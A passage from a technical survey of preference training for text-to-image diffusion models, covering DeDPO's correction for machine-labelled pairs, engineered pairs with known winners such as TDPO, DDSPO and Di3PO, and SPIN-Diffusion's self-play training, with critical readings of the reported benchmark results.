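| | Pairs | Machine prefers the painting | People prefer the painting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-labelled pairs | 250 | 180 (72%) | 105 (42%) |
| Other pairs | 750 | 520 (69%) | unknown |
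| All pairs | 1,000 | 700 (70%) | unknown |

Using the human label where there is one and the machine label everywhere else teaches the model the wrong preference. The painting wins 105 + 520 = 625 of the 1,000 pairs, so DPO fits a preference of 62.5% for paintings, although most people prefer the photographic image. Adding more machine-labelled pairs increases the error by moving the fitted rate toward the machine's 70%. Pham and colleagues write this naive loss with a separate average for each set, which gives the 250 human labels as much total weight as the 750 machine labels. The fitted rate is then 56%, which still favours paintings.

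### Deriving the correction

The derivation treats DPO as a yes-or-no prediction. Let $y$ be a prompt with two images in arbitrary order, and let $z$ be 1 if a person prefers the second image and 0 if they prefer the first. If $p$ is the model's probability that the second image wins, the loss for a label $a$ is

$$\ell(y, a) = -a \log p - (1-a)\log(1-p)$$

The developer would like to minimize the average loss over all $N$ pairs with human labels $z$, but has only machine labels $\hat g$ for most of them. Adding and subtracting the machine-label loss gives

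$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all}} \ell(y, z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all}} \ell(y, \hat g) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all}} \big[\ell(y, z) - \ell(y, \hat g)\big]$$

The first term on the right needs only machine labels. The second is the average error from using them, and a random sample is enough to estimate an average. Replacing it with the average over the $n$ human-labelled pairs gives the debiased loss:

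$$L_{\text{DeDPO}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all}} \ell(y, \hat g) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human-labelled}} \big[\ell(y, z) - \ell(y, \hat g)\big]$$

In the example, the machine's rate over all pairs is 70%. In the pairs with both kinds of label, the human rate is 30 points below the machine's, so the corrected rate is 40%. This is slightly lower than the 42% from human labels alone because the formula also adjusts for which pairs were sampled. The machine chose the painting in 72% of the human-labelled pairs, compared with 70% of all pairs, which suggests that the sample happened to contain a few too many good paintings.

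Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Self-Training*, had proposed this loss for classifying images and detecting objects, using an idea from causal inference. They point out that simply pooling the labels gives the same loss, except with $1/N$ instead of $1/n$ in front of the correction. The pooled loss therefore corrects the machine's errors only on the pairs that people labelled, while the debiased loss treats those pairs as representative of all the others.

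The two terms combine into a single target for each pair. For a pair without a human label, the target is $\hat g$. For a human-labelled pair it is

$$\hat g + \frac{N}{n}\,(z - \hat g)$$

When people label a quarter of the pairs, $N/n$ is 4. If the person and the machine agree, the target is their shared label. If the machine's label is 1 and the person's is 0, the target is −3. An undecided model then gets a push of 3.5 from this pair, seven times the push from an ordinary one. Unlike in ordinary DPO, the push never shrinks to zero, because the loss keeps falling without limit as the model grows more certain. Similar machine-labelled pairs should counteract this push, unless the model memorizes the disputed pairs individually.

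Zhu and colleagues found that minimizing the loss directly could make training unstable, so they phased in the correction. DeDPO's formula applies the correction at full strength throughout. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) starts with the human comparisons and then shifts toward machine-labelled data, the opposite order from Zhu and colleagues.

### When the bias cancels

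The correction is unbiased if the human-labelled pairs are a random sample of the whole set and the machine labeller wasn't trained on those human labels. A labeller that has memorized them will reproduce them on the pairs used to measure its errors, so the correction shrinks toward zero while the errors on other pairs remain.

Self-training has this flaw because the generator learns from the human labels and then labels the remaining pairs itself. Pham and colleagues considered using half of the human labels to train the labeller and half for the correction, but say this does serious damage when labels are scarce. Zrnic and Candès (2023) propose a less wasteful solution for statistical estimates in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*. They train several labellers, each on a different part of the human data, and check each one on the part it didn't see. For self-training, that would mean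 fine-tuning several diffusion models. An off-the-shelf labeller such as Qwen avoids the problem.

Even when both conditions hold, the loss is unbiased only relative to the recorded human choices. If some of those choices were careless, the correction pulls the model toward them too.

### What happens when human labels are few

An unbiased correction can still be far off if it rests on a small sample. The simplest case is estimating one rate, as in the painting example. If both human and machine labels are split about evenly between the two options, the variance of the corrected estimate is

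$$\frac{v}{n}\left[1 + \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)(1 - 2\rho)\right]$$

Here $v$ is the variance of one label, $v/n$ is the variance with human labels alone, and $\rho$ is the correlation between human and machine labels. The machine labels reduce the variance only if $\rho$ is above 0.5, which in this case means they match the human labels on more than 75% of pairs. The next table shows how many human labels alone would give the same precision as a set with 1,250 human and 3,750 machine labels.

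| Machine's agreement with people | Equivalent number of human labels |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 714 |
| 75% | 1,250 |
| 80% | 1,471 |
| 90% | 2,273 |
| 100% | 5,000 |

In Pham and colleagues' check on held-out pairs, Qwen agreed with users about 80% of the time and CLIP about 50%. By this calculation, Qwen's 3,750 labels are equivalent to only about 220 human ones, and CLIP's do more harm than good. An unlimited supply of Qwen's labels would raise the equivalent number of human labels only to about 1,560. These numbers are only a rough guide, because a diffusion model learns much more than one rate. Zhu and colleagues' general bound shows a similar pattern, in which the error shrinks with the total number of pairs if the machine labels are perfect, and otherwise with the number of human labels.

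*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) uses the same correction to estimate averages and confidence intervals. Its successor, *PPI++* (2023), multiplies the machine labels by a weight chosen from the data, whereas DeDPO keeps the weight at 1. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed weight, so a developer can give a bad labeller a weight near zero. At 80% agreement, the best weight in the example is 0.6, which makes the mixed set worth about 1,710 human labels. Choosing the weight adds some error, and *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that for normally distributed data the method beats human labels alone only if the correlation between machine and human labels is at least $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, which is 0.14 for 50 human labels and 0.03 for 1,250.

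### The experiments

The main training set, FiFA-5K, contains 5,000 human-labelled pairs from version 2 of Pick-a-Pic. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024) selected them in *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, favoring pairs with a large gap in PickScore and clear, varied prompts. Pham and colleagues kept the human labels on a quarter of the pairs and replaced the other labels with machine labels.

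The choice of pairs probably explains much of Qwen's 80%, since a large gap in PickScore usually means an obvious difference. On ImageReward's test pairs, *Test-Time Reasoning Through Visual Human Preferences with VLMs and Soft Rewards* (2025) found that the 7B version of Qwen 2.5 VL matched the labels only 51.0% of the time without further training, compared with 65.1% for a single person. Even a 7B Qwen model trained on human preferences reached only 72.8% on Pick-a-Pic's test set in *HPSv3* (2025). So a labeller may well fall below the 75% needed for the unweighted correction to help on ordinary pairs.

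These are the scores with Qwen as the labeller. The PickScore results use PartiPrompts, a set of about 1,600 test prompts, and the HPSv2 results use that benchmark's own prompts.

| Training | Human labels | Machine labels | SD 1.5: PickScore | SD 1.5: HPSv2 | SDXL: PickScore | SDXL: HPSv2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 1,250 | 0 | 21.76 | 27.76 | 22.57 | 28.34 |
| DPO, labels mixed | 1,250 | 3,750 | 21.71 | 27.39 | 22.61 | 28.71 |
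| DeDPO | 1,250 | 3,750 | 21.91 | 27.80 | 22.83 | 28.76 |
| DPO | 5,000 | 0 | 21.88 | 27.79 | 22.84 | 28.76 |

DeDPO matched training on all 5,000 human labels. The differences in PickScore are small, but so is the whole range of scores. In tests by Yang and colleagues, whose set-up gives somewhat different scores, training on their 5,000 pairs raised PickScore from 21.43 to 22.06 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 22.56 to 22.97 for SDXL. On a second training set, HPDv2, using fewer human labels did not lower the score. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 21.61 with either 1,250 or 5,000 human labels, 21.66 with DeDPO and 21.69 with human and machine labels simply mixed.

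The choice of labeller gives a less tidy picture. All these figures are PickScores after training on FiFA-5K.

| | Human labels only | Self-training | CLIP | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SD 1.5, labels mixed | 21.76 | 21.79 | 21.46 | 21.71 |
| SD 1.5, DeDPO | – | 21.84 | 21.90 | 21.91 |
| SDXL, labels mixed | 22.57 | 22.60 | 22.50 | 22.61 |
| SDXL, DeDPO | – | 22.62 | 22.57 | 22.83 |

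The paper highlights a 2.58% gain in HPSv2 over plain DPO, from 27.06 to 27.77, when CLIP supplies the labels for Stable Diffusion 1.5. But the same model scored 27.76 when trained on the 1,250 human labels alone, so nearly all of the gain comes from avoiding the harm that CLIP's labels do under plain DPO. The paper also highlights a 1.87% gain on the aesthetic predictor with Qwen's labels, from 5.33 to 5.43, compared with 5.38 for human labels alone.

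The PickScore result for CLIP on Stable Diffusion 1.5 is hard to explain. CLIP's labels were right half the time, so they contain almost no information about people's choices, yet adding them to the human labels raised the score from 21.76 to 21.90. When Pham and colleagues instead flipped 20% of the correct labels at random, DeDPO scored only 21.72, although those labels were far more accurate than CLIP's. If the score measured how well the method recovered human preferences, the more accurate labels should have scored higher. CLIP's 50% accuracy is also odd, since it matched people on 64.3% of ordinary pairs in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025). The enlarged targets on disputed pairs may have raised the score by acting like a higher learning rate. Training on the human labels alone at several learning rates would test this.

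### More machine labels

The researchers next held the human set at about 1,250 pairs and added machine-labelled ones for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Machine-labelled pairs (approx.) | DPO, labels mixed | DeDPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3,800 | 21.71 | 21.91 |
| 8,800 | 21.82 | 21.92 |
| 38,800 | 21.70 | 21.96 |
| 98,800 | 21.69 | 21.89 |

Plain DPO stayed almost flat, ending slightly below where it started. DeDPO also stayed flat, about 0.1 to 0.25 points higher. This is roughly what the variance calculation predicts for a fixed number of human labels. Training length may also have affected the results. If every run took the 1,000 steps of 128 pairs that the paper gives for this model, training used each pair about 26 times in the smallest set and 1.3 times in the largest.

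In another test, the human share stayed at 25% while the total grew from 5,000 to 100,000 pairs. Plain DPO's score went from 21.71 to 21.70 and DeDPO's from 21.91 to 21.87. The lack of improvement is more surprising here, because the number of human labels grew twentyfold. Pham and colleagues suggest that the added Pick-a-Pic pairs were noisier than the original 5,000, which would fit how Yang and colleagues selected them.

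### Did the method recover human preferences?

The scores are at least repeatable. Across 15 test runs with different random seeds, DeDPO's PickScore had a standard deviation below 0.01 on both models, so random variation in image generation doesn't explain a gap of 0.2. It's unclear from the paper whether training also used different seeds.

PickScore is a poor measure here, however, because it helped select the training pairs. Its agreement with people is also limited. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) lists its accuracy on ImageReward's data as 61.6%, compared with 65.7% for HPSv2. A difference of 0.03 between DeDPO and fully human-labelled DPO is therefore very weak evidence of which images people would choose.

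Gemini 2.5 Flash, rather than human raters, compared the models on 200 prompts. It preferred DeDPO's SDXL images to those from fully human-labelled DPO by about 57% to 30% on both overall preference and visual appeal. Pham and colleagues count this in the method's favor, but the debiased loss is meant to reproduce the result of full human labelling, so if it worked perfectly, the two models would tie. Gemini may share some of Qwen's biases. Pham and colleagues praise DeDPO's images for including small details from the prompt, which users often overlooked in the paper's own analysis of label bias. Some of the advantage could therefore come from machine bias that the correction didn't remove.

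Vision-language models are unreliable judges in other settings too. In *TASTE* (2026), a study of graphic design, their choices often depended on which image came first. Even the choices that stayed the same when the order changed matched the majority of designers only 55% to 66% of the time. *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (2026) handles the order problem by judging each pair twice, with the images swapped the second time. Developers could do the same when labeling training pairs with such a model.

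A more direct test would need no new data. Pham and colleagues could use the users' labels they hid on 3,750 pairs to measure how often DeDPO's implicit reward orders those pairs as the users did, then compare that rate with the rate for DPO trained on the 1,250 visible human labels.

### When the human-labelled pairs aren't a random sample

Human labels are expensive, so a developer might collect them only for the pairs that seem most informative, or from whichever users volunteer. Either choice can bias the adjustment. Suppose half of the 1,000 pairs in the painting example are clear and half are subtle. On clear pairs, people choose the painting 10 points less often than the machine does, and on subtle pairs 50 points less often. The correct adjustment is −30 points, which lowers the machine's 70% to 40%. If 200 of the 250 human labels are on clear pairs, the estimated adjustment is only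 −18 points and the fitted rate is 52%. Because this rate is above 50%, the model again learns the wrong order, even though the loss is supposed to be unbiased.

Zhu and colleagues solve this by weighting the correction by how common each kind of pair is in the full set relative to the human-labelled sample. Here a clear pair would get a weight of 0.625 and a subtle one 2.5, which restores the −30 points. The developer has to know these proportions, and weighting cannot help if people labelled no subtle pairs. Large weights also increase the variance.

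Pham and colleagues report little gain from weights that vary by pair, and say they often choose pairs for human labelling uniformly at random. Random selection makes the correct weights all equal, so the finding doesn't show that weighting is unnecessary when selection isn't random. Weighting may matter in their own test with a fixed human set. If the 1,250 human-labelled pairs all came from the original FiFA-5K, they had larger PickScore gaps than most of the pairs added later, and Qwen's errors on them would understate its errors on the rest.

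## Pairs whose better image is known in advance

DeDPO needs human labels because machine rankers make mistakes of unknown kinds. Developers can avoid ranking altogether by making the loser worse on purpose. If a generator makes one image for "three red apples on a plate" and another for "apples", the first should fit the full prompt better, so nobody has to compare them. ViPO's prompt-match category and the version of Curriculum-DPO that blanks out part of the prompt both use this idea. *SUDO* (2025) uses a damaged copy of the winning image as the loser.

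### One image, two captions

*Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses one image and two captions for each training example. The original caption is the winner, and the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash writes the loser by changing one element, such as the number of trees, an object's material, a pose or the weather. Because both captions are paired with the same image, the winner and loser can't differ in beauty or style.

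The method, text preference optimization, asks how likely each caption is, given the image. If fine-tuning doesn't change how common the captions are, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(c \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(c \mid x)} = \log\frac{p_\theta(x \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

The last term depends only on the image, so it cancels between the two captions. With $s$ again standing for the change in denoising error, the DPO form of the loss, TDPO, is

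$$L_{\text{TDPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\big(s(x, c^w, t, \theta) - s(x, c^l, t, \theta)\big)\Big)$$

The network denoises the same noisy image twice, once with each caption. The loss falls as the right caption's advantage over the wrong one grows relative to the reference model.

TKTO, the other form, adapts KTO, which learns from single examples marked good or bad:

$$L_{\text{TKTO}} = -\mathbb{E}\,\sigma\Big(\omega\big(-\beta\, s(x, c, t, \theta) - z_0\big)\Big)$$

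Here $\omega$ is 1 for the original caption and −1 for an altered one. The baseline $z_0$ is the average implicit reward in the batch, or zero if that average is negative.

Both losses reward the network for denoising badly under the altered caption, and image quality declined after several hundred training steps. Xian and colleagues therefore limit this reward. Once the error under the altered caption exceeds the reference model's error by a set amount, increasing it further no longer lowers the loss.

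They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 in two stages, first with SFT on about 780,000 captioned DALL·E 3 images, then with preference training on 100,000 of them. For comparison, they ran Diffusion-DPO with the DALL·E 3 image as the winner and an image from the SFT model as the loser. The table gives win rates over the untuned model on PartiPrompts.

| | PickScore | CLIP | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
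| SFT only | 69.1% | 52.4% | 63.3% | 73.8% |
| Diffusion-DPO, loser drawn from the altered caption | 71.1% | 54.1% | 49.9% | 64.9% |
| Diffusion-DPO, loser drawn from the original caption | 69.9% | 52.3% | 46.4% | 63.3% |
| Diffusion-KTO, loser drawn from the altered caption | 73.5% | 52.6% | 63.7% | 71.6% |
| TDPO | 74.6% | 57.3% | 70.2% | 78.8% |
| TKTO | 73.6% | 57.3% | 70.6% | 77.3% |

SFT alone produced most of the lead over the untuned model, and TDPO added 5 to 7 points. The two Diffusion-DPO runs scored similarly, so altering the caption made little difference there. A DALL·E 3 image and a Stable Diffusion 1.5 image differ in so many ways that one wrong detail hardly matters. Using a single image removes those other differences.

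In another experiment, Xian and colleagues trained with TDPO on Pick-a-Pic's winning images, again with altered captions, and tested on Pick-a-Pic prompts. TDPO won 62.6% of comparisons by CLIP, slightly more than the 61.2% for SFT, but only 75.8% by HPSv2, compared with 84.2% for SFT. The SFT figures come from an earlier paper, so the training may differ, but the pattern makes sense for a method whose pairs differ only in how well the text matches the image. The paper describes this experiment as using no human annotation, but Pick-a-Pic's users chose the winning images.

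The altered captions aren't always wrong. Gemini is given the caption but not the image, and its instructions allow it to add objects or adjectives. If it changes "a dog on a beach" to "a wet dog on a beach" and the dog in the picture is wet, the "losing" caption is more accurate. Spatial edits may be unreliable too, since "left" and "right" depend on the viewpoint. Leaving them out raised TKTO's HPSv2 win rate on PartiPrompts from 70.6% to 72.8%, while leaving out edits to objects and their number lowered its CLIP win rate from 57.3% to 56.1%.

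*InstructEngine* (2025) gives a reason to doubt the whole approach. Its researchers also tried examples with two texts and one image, but discarded them after concluding from the loss curves that they gave the generator no valid contrast. TDPO's gains over a converged SFT model suggest that a generator can learn from such examples, but the scores showing those gains all come from automatic scorers and one old base model.

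### Two predictions from one model

Diffusion-DPO trains every time step toward or away from the noise that the program added to a finished image. Kim, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision*, argue that this noise is a poor guide to what the model does when it generates. Their method, DDSPO, replaces it with two predictions from a denoising model, one better and one worse. The version that needs no labels gets both from the reference model:

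1. A program deletes 40–70% of the tokens (words or parts of words) in a prompt $c$, which leaves a degraded prompt $c^-$.
2. The reference model draws a winner $x^w$ from $c$ and a loser $x^l$ from $c^-$.
3. The program adds noise to both images at a random time step. The reference model predicts the noise in the winner using $c$, and the noise in the loser using $c^-$.
4. The model in training receives the full prompt both times. The loss keeps its prediction near the reference model's on the winner and pushes it away from the degraded prediction on the loser.

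In symbols,

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,(d^w - d^l)\big), \qquad d^w = \|\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x^w_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x^w_t, c)\|^2$$

$$d^l = \|\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x^l_t, c^-) - \epsilon_\theta(x^l_t, c)\|^2 - \|\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x^l_t, c^-) - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x^l_t, c)\|^2$$

Both predictions come from the same model, but only one uses the whole request, so that one should be better. Because the comparison applies at each step, it doesn't depend on which finished image looks better.

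The winner's term $d^w$ starts at zero and can only grow, so it holds the model near its starting point, and any improvement has to come from $d^l$. Suppose that, for one entry of the latent, the reference model predicts 0.50 with the full prompt and 0.40 with the degraded one, on both images. If the trained model's prediction moves to 0.52, $d^w$ rises to 0.0004 and $d^l$ to 0.0044. The loss falls because $d^l$ rises more than $d^w$. Restoring the missing words had raised the prediction from 0.40 to 0.50, and training has moved it further in the same direction.

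Guidance amplifies a similar difference between predictions with and without the prompt during generation. DDSPO therefore seems to build some extra guidance into the model's weights. Kim and colleagues tested a simple version of this explanation by training Stable Diffusion 1.4 to match a fixed target, the full-prompt prediction plus a multiple of the difference. This lowered the GenEval score from 0.42 to 0.32, while DDSPO raised it to 0.50. The result rules out the fixed target they tried, but a smaller multiple might have worked better, and DDSPO's loss can push the model's predictions in the same direction without going as far.

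The main experiment used 200,000 prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of user-written prompts, and compared different losses by training Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the same generated pairs. DSPO is another preference loss based on finished images. FID measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones, and lower is better.

| | GenEval | FID |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untuned | 0.4245 | 13.05 |
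| Diffusion-DPO | 0.4841 | 18.02 |
| DSPO | 0.4841 | 18.28 |
| DDSPO | 0.5045 | 16.39 |

Ordinary Diffusion-DPO achieved about three-quarters of DDSPO's gain, so most of the benefit comes from the pairs rather than from supervising each step. The rise in FID is a drawback, though Kim and colleagues attribute part of it to the difference between DiffusionDB's prompts and the photographs used for the test.

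DDSPO also raised the GenEval scores of newer and larger models. SDXL rose from 0.52 to 0.60, close to the 0.59 and 0.61 reached by two methods that rely on human labels or reward models. SANA rose from 0.68 to 0.73, SD3-Medium from 0.71 to 0.74, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, trained on only 25,000 prompt pairs, from 0.72 to 0.74. SD3-Medium's counting score dropped from 0.66 to 0.52 while its two-object score rose from 0.86 to 0.95, so the paper's claim that every subcategory improved is wrong for that model.

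Generating 200,000 pairs with SDXL took about five days on one H100 GPU, and training took another day. A variant that needs less compute generates no losing images. It applies the degraded prompt to a noisy copy of an unrelated winning image instead. Stable Diffusion 1.4 still reached 0.489 with this variant, so the losing image evidently matters less than the prompt used to denoise it.

### Two spellings on one background

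Text in images suits engineered pairs because a misspelling is wrong regardless of taste. *Di3PO* (Reddy, Malhi and colleagues, 2026) builds pairs in which only the spelling is meant to differ. A program changes 20% of a word's characters, for example turning "TASTE" into "TASTN". Gemini 2.5 describes a background, and the generator Imagen 3 draws one wide picture with a panel for each spelling. A program then splits the picture, and the panel meant to have the correct word becomes the winner.

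Drawing both panels at once keeps the backgrounds much more alike than two separate prompts would. Diffusion-DPO compares whole images, so if the winner also has warmer light and a tidier composition, training rewards those as well. When the backgrounds match and both images receive the same noise, the backgrounds' contributions to the gradient largely cancel, and the update comes mostly from the letters. The cancellation isn't exact, because the panels are not identical pixel for pixel and a change in the letters can affect the network's predictions elsewhere in the image.

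Gemini 2.5 then checks that the two panels have matching backgrounds and slightly different text, but not which panel has the correct spelling. If Imagen 3 swaps the words, or misspells both in different ways, the pair can pass with a wrong or meaningless label. A text-recognition program could catch these errors by comparing each panel with the requested word. ViPO labels its text pairs this way, but Reddy and colleagues use text recognition only to score the trained models.

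SDXL trained on just 300 pairs for 900 steps of 16 pairs each, about 48 passes over the data. The test used four images for each of 2,000 prompts. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the requested text. Character similarity is 1 for a perfect match.

| | Word error rate | Character similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SDXL, untuned | 0.722 | 0.131 |
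| SFT on the winners | 0.721 | 0.129 |
| DPO, different backgrounds | 0.745 | 0.129 |
| DPO, matching backgrounds | 0.646 | 0.164 |

Matching the backgrounds turned a small loss into a clear gain. SFT on the same winners had no effect, so SDXL's gain depended on the misspelled images and didn't come simply from copying Imagen 3's better lettering. SD3's word error rate also fell, from 0.676 to 0.576. Both models still got more than half of the words wrong. The scores measure only text, so they don't show whether other qualities suffered.

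*GlyphPrinter* (2026) addresses the same problem by changing the loss. Human annotators mark the correct and incorrect regions of text in each image, and the loss compares those regions within an image or across images. This requires human work, but the annotators can mark the errors a generator actually makes. Reddy and colleagues noticed that SDXL tends to repeat or omit letters. It may seldom make the kind of mistake Imagen 3 was used to draw, a neat but randomly substituted letter, and training a model to avoid images it would hardly ever produce mostly wastes effort.

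### When the known order misleads

A degraded prompt is likely to produce a worse image, but isn't certain to. The full prompt may contain more detail than the generator can handle and produce a jumbled image, while the shortened prompt produces a clean one with most of what the user wanted. The generator can also add a missing detail by chance. For example, when "three red apples on a plate" is shortened to "apples on a plate", the image will sometimes still show three red apples.

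*OSPO* (2025) checks for such cases before training. A multimodal language model splits the prompt into yes-or-no questions, such as whether there are three apples and whether they are red. Each image's score is the average difference between the probabilities of "yes" and "no":

$$S = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[p(\text{yes} \mid q_k) - p(\text{no} \mid q_k)\big]$$

The scores help filter and select the pairs. The check reintroduces a machine judge, but its task is easier than choosing the better of two images overall.

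People may prefer the image that fits the prompt worse. Pick-a-Pic's users, for example, often preferred photographic images when they had asked for a painting. A rule that always prefers the image made from the full prompt would label those pairs the other way, and without human labels nothing would correct the error.

How far a pair teaches only the intended difference is less clear than it seems. Kim and colleagues also had the language model LLaMA3-8B rewrite prompts to make images uglier, using terms such as "blurry" and "washed out". These are SDXL's scores after training on each kind of degraded prompt:

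| Degradation | GenEval | HPSv2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untuned | 0.523 | 27.89 |
| Deleted words | 0.605 | 28.64 |
| Uglier description | 0.581 | 28.78 |

Each kind worked best for its own purpose, but deleting words achieved 84% of the HPSv2 gain from uglier descriptions, and uglier descriptions achieved about 70% of the GenEval gain from deleting words. Much of the improvement therefore seems to be general, as it would be if DDSPO acted like extra guidance.

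In theory, crude defects should teach a model little. A pair has less effect on training once the model ranks its images correctly, and a model can learn to reject obviously defective images without learning to spell or count. The evidence so far doesn't show how crude a defect can be before it teaches little. Scores showed no consistent trend when Xian and colleagues increased the number of changes to a caption from one to three. In Kim and colleagues' tests, deleting words changed the content of the images most and also gave the best GenEval score. None of these defects was as crude as heavy blur or noise.

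If every label is correct, plain DPO keeps widening the margin between winner and loser indefinitely, because there are no wrong labels to eventually halt it. Developers then have to stop training early or limit the loser's influence, as Xian and colleagues do with their cap.

### From spelling to taste

Knowing the better image in advance is most useful for mistakes that are objective, common in generated images and rarely singled out in human labels. Spelling mistakes meet all three conditions. Mistakes in object attributes come close, and after DDSPO training, SD3-Medium's GenEval score for giving each object its own colour rose from 0.57 to 0.69. Counting mistakes should also qualify, but DDSPO deletes random words from the prompt, which doesn't target counting, and SD3-Medium's counting got worse. Changing "three" to "five" in the prompt while keeping the rest of the scene fixed, then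 counting the objects with a detector, would give a more direct signal.

For taste, the order of a pair is only as reliable as someone's idea of what is ugly. A prompt rewritten to include "washed out" counts as worse by rule, although a user may want that look. Human choices still have an advantage for this kind of judgment. SDXL trained on DDSPO's uglier descriptions scored 28.78 on HPSv2 and 22.70 on PickScore, slightly above Diffusion-DPO trained on Pick-a-Pic (28.55 and 22.61). But Liang and colleagues' step-by-step method, which also learns from Pick-a-Pic, reached 29.21 and 23.11. PickScore, at least, may be biased toward models trained on Pick-a-Pic. The only human study of DDSPO tested a version trained on Pick-a-Pic, so it is not known whether people prefer the images from the version trained without labels.

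## SPIN-Diffusion: training images against the model's own output

A developer can also know in advance which image is better without damaging a prompt or a picture. If a collection of captioned images is better than what the model can make, an image from the collection should usually beat the one the model generates from the same caption. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea in SPIN-Diffusion, which needs only one good image per prompt.

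Self-play means training a program against earlier versions of itself. It had already worked for backgammon, chess and Go when Chen, Deng and colleagues applied it to text with a method called SPIN, in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024). All four researchers behind SPIN-Diffusion had worked on SPIN.

### One round of training

Call the current version of the model $\theta_k$. A round has four steps:

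1. The program takes a prompt $c$ and its training image $x$, which is the winner.
2. The current version $\theta_k$ generates an image $x'$ for the same prompt, which is the loser.
3. A new copy of the model trains on these pairs, with $\theta_k$ frozen as the reference model.
4. The trained copy becomes $\theta_{k+1}$. In the next round it generates the new losers and serves as the new reference model.

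The winners stay the same throughout. The losers come from the current model at the start of each round, but the pairs are still off-policy because the winners are not generated by the model.

With $s_k$ standing for the change in denoising error relative to $\theta_k$, the loss is

$$L(\theta, \theta_k) = \mathbb{E}\;\ell\Big(-\beta_t\big(s_k(x, c, t, \theta) - s_k(x', c, t, \theta)\big)\Big)$$

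Here $\beta_t$ includes a weight for the time step. Yuan and colleagues used the logistic loss, $\ell(u) = \log(1 + e^{-u}) = -\log\sigma(u)$, so this is the Diffusion-DPO loss with a different source of losers and a reference model that changes every round.

SPIN-Diffusion is derived from a two-player game. One player tries to score denoising paths from the training images higher than paths from its opponent. The opponent tries to earn a high score without moving far from $\theta_k$. A generative adversarial network (GAN) uses a similar contest but alternates between training two separate networks. In SPIN-Diffusion, the opponent's best strategy has a formula like the one for $\pi^*$ in DPO. If the scoring player uses the log-ratio of the new model's probability to the old one's, the formula gives back the new model, so the program can create the next opponent by copying the new model's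 weights.

The gradient has two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta L = \mathbb{E}\Big[w\,\big(\underbrace{\nabla_\theta\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c)\|^2}_{\text{matching}} - \underbrace{\nabla_\theta\|\epsilon' - \epsilon_\theta(x'_t, c)\|^2}_{\text{pushing}}\big)\Big]$$

The matching term improves denoising on the training image, as SFT does, while the pushing term worsens it on the image from the old version of the model. As in Diffusion-DPO, the weight $w$ shrinks once the model orders the pair correctly.

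### Where training settles

Suppose 80% of the training images for the prompt "a fox" are watercolours and the rest are photographs, while the model currently makes 40% watercolours. A watercolour beats a photograph in 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of pairs, and a photograph beats a watercolour in 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%, so training moves the model toward watercolours. Once the model makes 80% watercolours, each of these outcomes occurs in 16% of pairs, so their effects cancel and the pairs no longer favour either style.

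Yuan and colleagues prove two general results. Both assume that $\ell$ is convex, never rises as the margin grows, and has a negative slope at zero.

- **Training can continue until SFT has nothing left to improve.** If $\theta_k$ does not minimize the ordinary denoising loss on the training images, there is some choice of $\beta_t$ for which it does not minimize the SPIN-Diffusion loss either. The next round then changes the model.
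- **Training can stop when the model matches the training images.** If the model's distribution of images for each prompt equals that of the training images, $\theta_k$ minimizes the SPIN-Diffusion loss.

The second result holds because, when winners and losers come from the same distribution, swapping them doesn't change the average loss. Convexity then implies that no model can have a lower loss than the current one. For the same reason, random labels shouldn't move a DPO-trained model on average.

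Neither result shows that training reaches this point, because both assume that each round finds the exact minimum of the loss, whereas real rounds stop after a few hundred steps. The two proofs also treat the losing image differently. The first follows the denoising steps that the old model took to produce it, while the second adds fresh noise to the finished image, as the practical version of the method does. They agree only if the old model's denoising is accurate for its own images at every noise level.

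Yuan and colleagues conclude that SFT can't improve a model once SPIN-Diffusion has converged. This follows from the first result, but it doesn't mean that SPIN-Diffusion has a better optimum in theory. If the network can represent the training distribution exactly, that distribution is the optimum for both methods. Any advantage for SPIN-Diffusion therefore has to come from how training approaches that optimum or from the limits of real networks.

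Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Discriminative Optimization*, explain why those limits might matter. Ordinary training heavily penalizes a model for giving very low probability to any training image, so a network with limited capacity spreads its probability too widely, including over poor images. Training the model to distinguish real images from its own samples shifts probability back toward the real ones. Their method does this with a closely related loss but doesn't pair the images.

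They also work out where one round ends if training finds the exact minimum. The same calculation for SPIN's paired loss, with exact probabilities in place of denoising errors, gives

$$p_{k+1} \propto p_k^{\,1 - 1/\beta}\; p_{\text{data}}^{\,1/\beta}$$

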